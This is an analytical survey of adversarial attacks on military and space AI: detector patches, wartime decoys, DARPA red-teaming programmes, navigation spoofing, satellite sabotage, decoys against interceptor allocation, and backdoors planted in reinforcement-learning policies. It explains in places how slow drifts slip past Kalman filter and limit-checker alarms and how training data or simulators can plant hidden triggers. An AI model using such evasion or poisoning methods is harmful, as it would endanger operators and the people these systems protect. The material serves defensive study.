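Slightly lowering the sampling rate, a change listeners would not notice, therefore did about four times as much damage as the adversarial noise. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the noise came from a method designed to fool transcription software, not a program that recognises speakers. The noise also failed when the team sent it by radio, because ordinary static drowned it out. Zhang and colleagues were less dismissive of newer audio attacks, one of which had worked over the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory tests. But they could not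 reproduce some other published attacks and suspected that the researchers had reported only their best examples.

Overall, they concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, and that conventional methods were often cheaper, more practical and more effective. They also argued that an attacker may be able to use each pattern only once, because a defender who discovers it can retrain the AI to resist it. They expected software updates to take hours once a fix existed. They said that discovering the attack depended on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts, but gave no figure for how long it would take. Missed targets draw no attention, so an enemy could use the same pattern many times before anyone discovered it.

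The RAND study left false targets for later work. It noted that decoys could overwhelm the people who review detections, and that defenders could respond by training the recognition system on the false alarms. That may work over days of surveillance, but a missile defence system that fires at a decoy has already used up the interceptor. RAND's conclusion therefore covers only one kind of deception, in an unusually forgiving setting where a person has time to check.

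### Physical tests since 2022

Patches have sometimes worked better on real cars than they did on RAND's Jeep. In outdoor tests by Du and colleagues, cited by Woo and Lee, a patch on the car's roof cut the detector's objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its usual value. A usual score of 0.9 would fall to between 0.18 and 0.31, low enough to hide the car from a detector with a threshold of 0.5 but not from one with a threshold of 0.1. Patterned strips on the ground around the car worked best in digital tests, reducing objectness by 85.5%, but the roof patch worked better outdoors because the camera saw it more consistently.

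These results are only weak evidence that RAND's conclusion is out of date. The attackers again had full access to the detector, and the tests date from 2022 or earlier, so the two conflicting sets of field results are about equally old. One explanation for such disagreements, which Shrestha and colleagues cite from Lian and colleagues, is that nobody can fully control outdoor conditions, so physical attacks are often compared under mismatched conditions. Shrestha and colleagues ran their own main test in simulation for that reason.

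Many recent "physical" tests of camouflage have used miniatures. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests on printed 1:24-scale models of an Audi. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports projecting patterns onto plastic cars 18 centimetres long, in near darkness to improve the contrast. Such tests check whether a pattern still works when captured by a real camera, but they leave out haze, mud, hard sunlight, vibration and the difficulty of covering a full-size vehicle accurately, most of which would probably weaken the attack.

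*VFACamou* comes closer to military use because the clothing it describes is meant to keep working as a reconnaissance drone changes height and angle. If people also overlooked the clothing, RAND's objection that a conspicuous trick attracts a second look would not apply. Even a successful trial would not show how well the clothing works against a military system whose model, sensors and flight path the wearer does not know.

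### Deception in the war in Ukraine

In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian strategic bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. Some observers guessed that the tyres protected against drones, and others that they disguised the aircraft's heat. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave them as an example of how to confuse machine vision, saying that many models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Some missiles compare the view from an onboard camera with a stored picture of the target as they approach, and tyres could spoil the match by breaking up the aircraft's outline.

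The pictures prove that the tyres were there. Moore's explanation of how they could work is plausible, since in Woo and Lee's digital test even a random pattern on a car's roof badly degraded a car detector's performance, and few training pictures would show tyre-covered bombers. But there is no public evidence that the tyres made a missile miss, or that the Russian crews were trying to counter image-matching missiles. Comparing two pictures also doesn't require a neural network, so even if the tyres were proven to work, that might not count as an attack on AI.

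In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck bombers at several bases deep inside Russia, and footage showed tyres on some of the aircraft. The tyres did not protect those bombers. But Ukraine said that human pilots had flown the drones, with AI as a backup, so the raid was a poor test of how tyres affect machine recognition.

Russia has also painted silhouettes of aircraft on its airfields and darkened the bows and sterns of some Black Sea warships, which can make a ship look shorter from a distance. Outside analysts who had time to study satellite images recognised both tricks, but it is not publicly known whether the paint ever misled a drone or a missile.

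Decoys have a stronger record, though much of the evidence comes from one side. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. They said Russian drones spotted the copies and relayed their positions to ships, which fired. If that is right, Russia wasted scarce missiles on the decoys, and Ukraine needed no knowledge of Russian software to achieve this. The decoys fooled people, and a recogniser trained on pictures of the real launcher might well have made the same mistake.

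This wartime record supports RAND's view that simple methods often beat optimised patterns. It also suggests that showing the enemy false targets, which RAND left out, is more promising than hiding real ones, because it produced the best-documented successes.

### GARD and its tools

The US military had meanwhile paid for work on defences. DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) set out to find defences against broad classes of attack, because existing ones tended to stop only the particular attack they were built for. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced four public resources:

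- Armory, a virtual test bed for repeatable trials of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a collection of pictures for studying printed patches in real settings
- training material from Google Research with sample defences to practise on

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). He warned that a sticker could make a model mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending. Turek did not name any weapon that used the defences. GARD made models easier to test, but the answer to RAND's question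 depends on everything between the attacker and the model, so testing a model alone cannot provide it.

### SABER's tests of whole systems

A year later DARPA started a programme to measure that. The programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, says that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This presumably reflects what DARPA can discuss publicly, and an enemy that had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), criticises researchers for usually giving themselves the model's weights and complete control of its input. It treats their success rates as an upper bound that attacks may not reach in practice.

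SABER pays a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled vehicles under realistic conditions. The team may use physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic techniques. It could place a patch in the vehicle's path, break into a database to poison training images, or interfere with a sensor by radio. It could also combine techniques, for instance by stealing a model's weights through a cyberattack and using them to design a better patch. The attack has to work through the AI, so the team may alter the model's weights to make the vehicle steer badly but may not hack the steering directly.

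Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, explained this breadth in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He said earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, sensors, data links and the process that trains and delivers the model.

The plan has two exercises, each a nine-month series of four experiments:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
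|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal camera, satellite navigation, laser scanner, radar | Camera, possibly a thermal camera |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

These measures are much closer to military results than a fooling rate is. If a patch fools the ground vehicle's camera but the vehicle can still navigate with its laser scanner, its average speed barely changes and the attack scores poorly. An attack that makes the vehicle stop and recompute its route would score well even if every label stayed correct, so average speed can reflect latency attacks as well as integrity attacks.

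DARPA did not promise to give the red team passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model weights in advance. Its answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), add that the experiments will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. That would repeat RAND's CIFAR-10 comparison on real vehicles. The vehicle's own team will not necessarily train on data that the red team has poisoned. This condition is useful because published poisoning experiments usually start from the assumption that the bad data gets in.

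The programme's main score also counts the attacker's time and money. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines it as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 5 to 3 metres per second, which makes P 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the red team then finds a cheaper way to cause the same slowdown and C drops to 0.1, R rises to 2.5.

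That is a 25% improvement, which exceeds Bastian's 20% target for the third experiment, but the vehicle is no slower than before. Counting cost makes sense because RAND's main objection was that adversarial attacks are too much trouble. But readers of SABER's results would need P separately to know whether attacks had become more damaging or only less costly.

Work began only recently. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026, and Lockheed Martin won a $4.7 million contract later that month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The schedule allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If those months are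 counted from February, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 until early 2027, and the drone exercise would follow.

No results from either exercise appear to be public yet, and the full results may never be. Participants need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. The agency told bidders that making the vehicles more robust was outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers.

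## How can the navigation of a drone or a spacecraft be misled?

A drone can recognise every target correctly and still fail because it has miscalculated its own position. The Swedish strike drone relied on a map that people had drawn. A drone that miscalculates its position by 200 metres would apply such a map to the wrong area.

### Why designers want alternatives to satellite navigation

Most drones find their position with GPS or a similar satellite system. The receiver compares the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a tiny timing error can shift the result by hundreds of metres. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint on arrival that a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, but one that has been spoofed,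 or fooled by false signals, keeps reporting a wrong position. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but an attacker can still jam them, or record them and rebroadcast them with a delay.

Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, so radio interference does not affect them, but errors in the position calculated from their readings grow quickly. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the calculated position is off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. The vehicle needs an outside reference to correct this error, and cameras and laser scanners can provide one by observing the ground.

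DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, developed software that drives off-road vehicles in this way. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), the software works on any vehicle with suitable sensors and needs neither GPS nor a mapped route. In October 2025, Army engineers paired a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. A month later, soldiers sent lighter RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle. Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* describes the programme as part of a broader military move away from relying on GPS, along with inertial sensors, camera-based motion tracking and terrain matching.

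RACER's neural networks predict what the terrain is like where the sensors cannot yet see, such as beyond the crest of a hill, and the vehicle becomes more cautious when the evidence is ambiguous. An enemy who controls the ground could try to make a bad route look passable, or scatter odd objects to slow the vehicle. DARPA's account describes no test of such tricks. The programme's manager, Stuart Young, said retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. That would help an army respond to a newly discovered trick, but it leaves less time to check the new training images for poisoning.

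A drone can also match its sensor readings against a stored map. In one flight described in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), the researchers deliberately gave the software a starting position about 32 metres from the true one. The software corrected the error once the drone had flown over some trees. The method worked better in built-up areas, which have more distinctive shapes.

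War can make maps out of date, for instance by destroying buildings. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) describes how map-based navigation can then fail. The drone plans a route that would be correct from its assumed position, but flies it from somewhere else and arrives at the wrong place without detecting any error, which is the result an attacker would want.

### Attacks on cameras and laser scanners

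A vehicle can navigate by camera by finding the stored photograph that best matches its current view and using that photograph's coordinates as its own position. Comparing whole images would be slow, so a neural network first reduces each one to a short code. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) describes an attack on a system that splits the network's description of an image into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 256 standard ones. A small change to the image can change which standard piece is nearest. If enough of the eight replacements change, the code matches a photograph of a different place.

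Their white-box attack changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Before the attack, one network's best match for street pictures of Pittsburgh was within 25 metres of the true position 87.5% of the time. This rate fell to 65.4% under a standard attack and to 54.8% under one designed for these codes. With shorter codes, which save memory and time, the rate fell from 81.7% to 36.9%.

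Li and Shang then tested the attack on a ground robot and a drone, which matched ten camera frames a second against 500 stored pictures. Across all six routes combined, the position error was largest under their strongest attack and smallest with no attack, but they plot the errors without stating them in metres. Processing a frame took 55 milliseconds under attack instead of 32. That is still well within the 100 milliseconds between frames, so a monitor that checked only deadlines would have missed the attack. Li and Shang inserted the altered data directly into the robot's software, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could achieve the same effect by changing the scene in front of the camera.

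Occasional wrong matches may do little harm. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025), the position error rose sharply only when the attack affected 40% to 50% of the images. A detector that caught 75% of the attacked images roughly halved the mean error but barely changed the median or the maximum. A detector that caught 50% did not reduce the error. For a vehicle driving through a cleared lane in a minefield, the maximum error matters most.

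Attackers can mislead vehicles that navigate by lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to its surroundings. Lidar software works out how the vehicle has moved by lining up each scan with earlier ones. An attacker can fire laser pulses into the scanner so that it records surfaces that do not exist. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical traffic lane, against three popular algorithms on real ground vehicles.

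Such attacks used to work mainly in places with few distinctive shapes. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for cities and interiors. In simulation, the attack caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the older method. It succeeded almost every time in an indoor test with a real scanner, although this success rate comes from processing each recording 100 times with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle's software but must know its route and the scanner's specifications. Scanners that randomise the timing of their pulses may resist the attack.

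As a safeguard, lidar software ignores a pair of points from successive scans if they are too far apart to belong to the same surface. The experiment also showed that the attack did the most damage when the false surface moved almost as far between scans as this limit allowed. If it moved farther, the software discarded the false points.

### How a filter can follow a slow drift

Most vehicles combine their sensors with a filter, usually some version of the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. At each update, the filter predicts the vehicle's position from the last estimate and the vehicle's motion, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

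difference = measurement − prediction

new estimate = prediction + K × difference

K is a weight between 0 and 1 that is high when the filter treats the sensor as more precise than its own prediction. If the difference between the measurement and the prediction is implausibly large, the filter rejects the measurement. Engineers often set the limit at about three times the normal spread of the differences, so a spread of 5 metres would give a limit of 15 metres.

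This works well against faults that cause sudden jumps, but it can miss a slow drift. Suppose a drone receives ten position measurements a second, and an attacker shifts them by an extra 0.1 metres at each update. If the filter follows every measurement, each new one differs from its prediction by only 0.1 metres, well within the 15-metre limit. After a minute, the 600 shifts add up to 60 metres.

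| False measurement | K | Largest difference from the prediction | Rejected at 15 m? | Error after a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of 60 m | 1 | 60 m | Yes | None |
| Drift of 0.1 m per update | 1 | 0.1 m | No | 60 m |
| Drift of 0.1 m per update | 0.1 | 1 m | No | 59 m |

Giving the measurements less weight in the filter hardly helps, as the last row shows. The filter's estimate lags behind the false measurements, but the difference settles at 0.1 ÷ K, or 1 metre. To push that above 15 metres, K would have to be below 0.007, and the filter would then give the sensor almost no weight. The autopilot steers to cancel the apparent drift, so the drone moves 60 metres the other way while its display shows it on course.

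These figures assume that no independent sensor corrects the filter. The false drift in the example is 1 metre per second, and a camera or wheel sensor that measures speed accurately would soon reveal it. Inertial sensors could also reveal it at first, but their own errors build up over time and could mask a slower drift.

Nagata and colleagues built a defence on this kind of comparison. Their software checks the speed and direction calculated from lidar against inertial measurements, and switches to inertial navigation if the two differ too much. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the spoofing. It prevented abrupt errors from building up, but it might not stop an attacker who introduces errors gradually. The researchers also found it hard to choose the alarm settings when they did not know the route in advance, as they often would not on a battlefield.

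### Approaching another satellite

A spacecraft that repairs a satellite or removes debris has to know the other object's pose, which is its position and orientation. Cameras use less power than lidar or radar, so researchers train neural networks to estimate the pose from images.

The most accurate networks are slow. In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) reduced the mean attitude error to 1.17° and 1.56° on two standard sets of laboratory images. One pass through their network took 133.8 milliseconds on a small Nvidia computer. Their most accurate version runs three networks on four rotations of each image, so its twelve passes would take about 1.6 seconds if that computer ran them one after another. A spacecraft approaching at 10 centimetres per second would move 16 centimetres in that time.

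Nabil Aouf's group at City St George's, University of London, worked with the European Space Agency (ESA) to find out how an attack could affect such a network. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) simulated a spacecraft approaching Jason-1, a satellite that measured ocean height, from 60 metres away to 10 metres. They generated 32,500 images along 13 paths to train and test the network. Without an attack, the network's average errors were 0.49 metres in position and 0.68° in orientation.

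The attack changed every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increased the network's error. Pixel values ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The researchers started the attack at one of six distances from the satellite and continued it for 5, 10, 15 or 20 camera frames, giving 24 combinations for each value of ε.

| Change to each pixel (ε) | Approaches that missed the target position |
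|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 24 |
| 0.05 | 10 of 24 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 24 |
| 0.3 | 13 of 24 |
| 0.5 | 13 of 24 |

Attacks were more effective when they lasted longer and began closer to the satellite. Stronger changes did not always do more harm, but the researchers report only one outcome per combination, so chance may explain the low figure at 0.1. The strongest change turns a mid-grey pixel black or white, so it must be visible, although Quadir describes the changes as imperceptible in *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, a university news article. The weakest change, which would be hardest to see, never made the spacecraft miss.

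The simulation also made the spacecraft unusually easy to mislead. Its guidance set each new position directly from the network's latest estimate, with no filter to reject a sudden jump and no model of the spacecraft's inertia. *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations* (2023) describes a more realistic system, in which a Kalman filter uses the network as one of its sources of measurements. That system also retrains the network during flight using the filter's estimates, which helps the network adapt to real images. But if the filter had followed a slow false drift, the retraining could teach the network the same error.

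To detect attacks, Wang and colleagues used SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature inside the network contributed to its output. An attacked image may look normal but produce an unusual pattern of contributions. They trained a second neural network to distinguish these patterns from those of normal images. In three simulated approaches, it classified 99.21% of frames correctly on average, and about 97% to 99% when the change to the image was weakest. At the average rate, it would misclassify about 20 frames in an approach of 2,500, and the figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. The detector was also tested on the same type of attack it had trained on. An attacker who knew about the detector might design a change that misleads the pose network while keeping the contributions normal.

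Accuracy was lower outside the simulation. It was 96.29% on photographs of a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1 with the attack added digitally, and fell to 80% when the team projected the pattern onto the model, according to ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024). The projector test is the closest to an attack from outside the spacecraft, although it took place in a laboratory, at short range and against an AI model the attackers fully understood.

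The same project tested a simulated Mars landing, in which three neural networks took turns steering the lander as it descended. Without an attack, they landed it safely in all 300 test runs. The better of two detectors was 97.89% accurate when an attack continued until touchdown, but 92.92% accurate when the attack stopped after 30 steps and left the lander in a situation its networks had not been trained for. As in the Jason-1 simulation, the weakest changes were the hardest to detect but never prevented a safe landing.

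ESA notes that the project did not examine in any depth what a spacecraft should do after an alarm. A chaser ten metres from a satellite cannot just ignore its only camera and continue. Aouf's group has since turned to making the networks themselves harder to mislead, and has also tried a different design. In *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations*, Khalil, Wang and Aouf (2026) use a network only to find known points on the target, then calculate the pose by geometry. The software discards points that do not fit the target's rigid shape. In simulated docking, this reduced position errors to below 0.30% and attitude errors to below 1.14°. These figures do not measure resistance to attack, and an attacker who shifted all the points consistently might still get past the geometric check.

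### Attacks from inside the spacecraft

Apart from the projector test, these experiments assume that someone can alter an image between the camera and the network. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) considered how an attacker could gain that access. They ran two attacks in a simulation of NASA's core Flight System (cFS), open-source software that many spacecraft use, together with a NASA platform for testing AI on board.

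For the first attack, they trained a small model on data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. It predicted changes in the rocket's velocity, which a guidance system could use to plan a landing. They assumed that an attacker had broken into the ground network and could load software onto the spacecraft. Their malware retrained the model with too high a learning rate, which sets how far the model's weights move at each training step:

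new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The weight settles near its best value if the rate is suitable, but if the rate is too high, each step overshoots by more than the last. For example, if each step multiplies the distance from the best value by −1.7, the weight is about 40,000 times as far from that value after 20 steps as it was at the start. In the experiment, the mean squared error rose from about zero to as much as 8.8 × 10²⁵.

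Such an enormous error would ruin the guidance, but even a crude limit on plausible velocities would detect it and reject the model's output. An attacker with that much access could do more harm with a small, consistent error that stayed within the limit.

The second attack used video from the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover had matched camera images to a map to choose a safe landing place, and the researchers used a crater-recognition model as a stand-in for that system. Their malware added random noise to each frame before it reached the model. The model had identified unsafe places with more than 50% confidence, but after the attack it could not find the craters. Thummala and colleagues show this in sample frames but give no overall detection rate. The noise was not optimised to mislead the model, so the test is weak evidence of how well Perseverance's actual system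 would resist a skilled attack.

The two experiments show that an attacker with access to the flight software could sabotage its AI, so later work has focused on how an attacker might gain that access. *SpyChain* (2025) argues that earlier research on malicious satellite software relied too heavily on insiders who could edit the core code. It considers a third-party component a more plausible route, because satellite builders buy such components and install them on top of the core software. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) starts with one malicious component already running and examines whether the rest of the flight software can confine it. The component exploits no further flaws and uses only its existing permissions.

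Engineers at ESA's operations centre helped to identify poisoning of the ground-based models that analyse satellite telemetry as one of the main real-life threats to AI in space operations, according to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025). ESA responded with a public competition to find hidden triggers in forecasting models. The organisers point out that a new mission phase or an unfamiliar sequence of commands can look like poisoning, so experts need to see a suspected trigger before they can judge it.

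### Why stealth matters more on a satellite

A slow attack can build up a larger error on a satellite, which may operate for years, than on a small drone, which may fly for half an hour. Suppose an attacker shifts a satellite's measured attitude by 0.001° per hour and nothing corrects it. The error would be negligible after half an hour, but after a year it would be 8.8°, enough to move the centre of a camera's view by 77 kilometres on the ground from an altitude of 500 kilometres. Operators would probably notice the misplaced images long before then, but they might first suspect an ageing sensor or radiation damage.

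In *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma*, McAmis, Willison and colleagues (2026) tested faster attacks of this kind at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They simulated a satellite that found its orientation with star trackers, cameras that recognise patterns of stars. One star tracker contained malicious software, which a supplier could have installed before launch. The satellite ran cFS with its limit checker, which can switch off a sensor if its readings leave a set range or change too quickly or too slowly.

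The satellite had to turn to a new attitude and hold it, which normally took less than 30 seconds. The researchers summed its pointing error over time, in radian-seconds, so a lower total is better.

| Situation | One star tracker | Three star trackers |
|---|---|---|
| All honest, suitable limits | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| One sends false readings within the limits | 161–230 | 74–157 |
| One sends correct readings late, in pairs | 5.6 | 5.2 |
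| All honest, limits too strict | Up to 169 | Up to 169 |

The false readings stayed within the limits and never triggered an alarm, yet in every test the satellite failed to reach its target attitude. Two uncompromised star trackers reduced the error but could not prevent the failure, because the software combined all three readings. Stricter limits did not solve the problem either, because they could switch off uncompromised star trackers during an ordinary turn, which did as much harm as many of the attacks.

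The late readings barely affected the satellite when it had three star trackers. Larger bursts lengthened the turn by about 3.4%, or roughly a second in a 30-second manoeuvre. With only one star tracker, bursts of three or more late readings usually made the turn fail, even though every reading was correct.

McAmis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the three star trackers would catch this false-data attack. The comparison would be less useful if two of them came from the same compromised supplier and reported the same false attitude. More checks also take up space in the limit checker. The tests of this one subsystem used 51 of the 176 default slots, before the researchers had added any for the satellite's power or temperature.

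## How can an AI that allocates interceptors, sensors or satellite beams be misled?

An allocator assigns scarce assets, such as interceptors, sensor time and satellite beams, to a list of threats, requests or users. An attacker can make it waste those assets by corrupting the list, without breaking into the allocator itself.

### Assigning interceptors to threats

Engineers call the missile-defence version the weapon-target assignment problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write its basic form as

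minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of threat j, which reflects how important it is to destroy. pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor i destroys threat j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the allocator sends that interceptor to that threat and 0 otherwise. Each interceptor goes to exactly one threat. The product is the chance that threat j survives everything fired at it, so the sum is the expected total value of the threats that get through.

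Suppose a defender has four interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill, and faces two missiles of equal value. With two interceptors per missile, each missile survives with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 0.18 missiles are expected to get through. If the attacker adds two decoys and the allocator classifies them as missiles of the same value, it sends one interceptor to each of the four objects. Each real missile then survives with probability 0.3, so 0.6 real missiles are expected to get through. The chance of at least one getting through rises from 17% to 51%.

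The allocator worked correctly in both cases. One interceptor per object is the best allocation against four real threats, so testing the allocator alone would reveal no fault.

| What the software accepts as real | Interceptors sent | Real missiles expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Both missiles | 2 to each | 0.18 |
| Both missiles and two decoys | 1 to each object | 0.60 |
| One missile (it dismisses the other as a decoy) | 4 to one missile | 1.01 |

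The last row shows the opposite mistake, which is worse in this example. If the attacker makes one real missile look like a decoy, the defender fires nothing at it and it certainly gets through.

A decoy does not have to be convincing to draw an interceptor. Suppose each interceptor hits 70% of the time and the software sets an object's value to q, its estimated probability of being a real missile. The first interceptor sent to a decoy lowers the expected surviving value by 0.7q. A second interceptor sent to a real missile valued at 1 lowers it by only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the first has probably destroyed the missile already. The allocator therefore starts diverting second interceptors to decoys once q exceeds 0.3. If interceptors hit 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.1, although each diversion then weakens the defense less.

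The defender could bring the expected number of surviving missiles back to 0.18 by firing eight interceptors instead of four. If time allows, it can also fire, check the result and fire again, which Pytlak and colleagues call shoot-look-shoot. Against two real missiles and no decoys, firing one interceptor at each and then the other two at whatever survived would cut the expected number of survivors from 0.18 to about 0.09. An attacker can remove that benefit without changing any labels by delaying the check until it is too late for a second shot. Adding two decoys also removes it, because firing one interceptor at each of the four objects uses all four in the first round.

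The system uses machine learning mainly to assess each threat before the allocation. Pytlak and colleagues describe models that classify an object as a drone, a fighter or a missile, and others that infer its intent from its distance, history and trajectory. An enemy could mislead the models that infer intent by flying a cheap drone towards a valuable site, without knowing anything about the software.

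A defender worried about attacks on learned allocators can sometimes use conventional optimisation instead, as Pytlak and colleagues do, though this gives no protection against decoys. In its plain form, a problem with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes to solve, which is far too long for missile defence. Reformulated versions can handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets if all the targets are known at the start. When new targets keep appearing, Pytlak and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly over a moving time window.

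False targets can waste sensor time too. Some of the models that Pytlak and colleagues review assign radars and weapons together, so a decoy can take up tracking time as well as an interceptor. Wang describes satellite scheduling as choosing the most valuable pictures a satellite can take in one pass. False alarms can displace genuine requests in such a schedule. Suppose a satellite has time for three pictures and has requests worth 5, 4 and 3 points. If an attacker adds two false alarms worth 6 points each, the satellite photographs both and only the 5-point request, losing 7 of the 12 genuine points. This example is hypothetical, but Shigol and colleagues cite research on faking fire detections in data from MODIS, a NASA instrument that observes the Earth.

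### Attacks on learned policies

Some researchers train the allocator, usually by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually develops a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training is slow, but the finished policy can choose actions quickly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services* that their satellite scheduler would need only milliseconds per decision on suitable hardware.

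An attacker can mislead such a policy by altering its observations. In the usual formulation, the attacker picks a small change δₜ to the observation at each step t so as to

minimise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], with every change no larger than ε

where rₜ is the policy's reward at step t. *CIVA* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker's program also learns by reinforcement, and gains a point whenever its victim loses one. This differs from fooling a classifier because each action affects what happens next. An attacker could accept a sensible decision now if it leaves the defender without interceptors a minute later.

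An attacker can also corrupt the policy's training, usually through the reward. The attacker inserts training samples that contain a trigger and rewards the policy for misbehaving when the trigger appears. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), some attacks need to alter only a few decisive moments, because those most influence what the policy learns. The paper's own attack used printed triggers and worked on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

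*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor in a policy without access to the rewards. Compared with earlier attacks that had this access, the attack performed equally well on policies that choose from a fixed list of actions and better on those that set continuous values such as speed. The hidden behaviour also carried over to real robots. These experiments did not involve allocators, but the simulator is an obvious weak point in missile defence because nobody can train a policy on thousands of real attacks. An attacker could also try to replace the policy after launch through a compromised software update. *AegisSat* (Li, Novruzov and colleagues, 2026) proposes authenticating updates to prevent this on satellites.

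The attacker can also leave the data alone and behave in a way that the policy handles badly. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this with programs that shared an environment with the victim agents. When the researchers retrained the victim agents against three such programs, the agents did not settle on a working policy, and their ordinary performance got worse. Adding noise to the observations did not help either, presumably because the observations were true. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports better results for training against altered observations. Armies already use feints to draw out an enemy's reserves. A feint designed around a particular policy might work better, but applying these results to interceptors is speculative.

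### Diverting a satellite's beams

The most detailed recent test of an attack on an allocator concerns communication satellites. Many of these satellites cannot cover their whole service area at once, so they switch their beams rapidly from place to place, a technique called beam hopping. Engineers have demonstrated beam hopping in orbit, but not yet with AI schedulers.

*JANUS* (Aviv, Idan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a constellation similar to Starlink. Each satellite divided its service area into 19 cells and had five beams, which it reassigned every 20 milliseconds according to demand. The attacker tried to cut off one cell using ordinary user terminals it had hacked. These sent normal traffic to users in other cells, which increased demand there and drew beams away from the targeted cell.

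The researchers tested this attack on two schedulers. One followed a simple rule, serving the five cells with the most data waiting. If the victim's cell ranked fourth, for example, the attacker only had to lift two lower-ranked cells above it to push it out of the top five. The other scheduler was trained by reinforcement learning.

| | Rule-based scheduler | Learned scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Victims without a beam in one decision, no attack | 25.7% | 25.1% |
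| Victims without a beam in one decision, under attack | 98.7% | 67–92% |
| Loss of victim's data throughput over 15 decisions | 99.7% | 78–81% |
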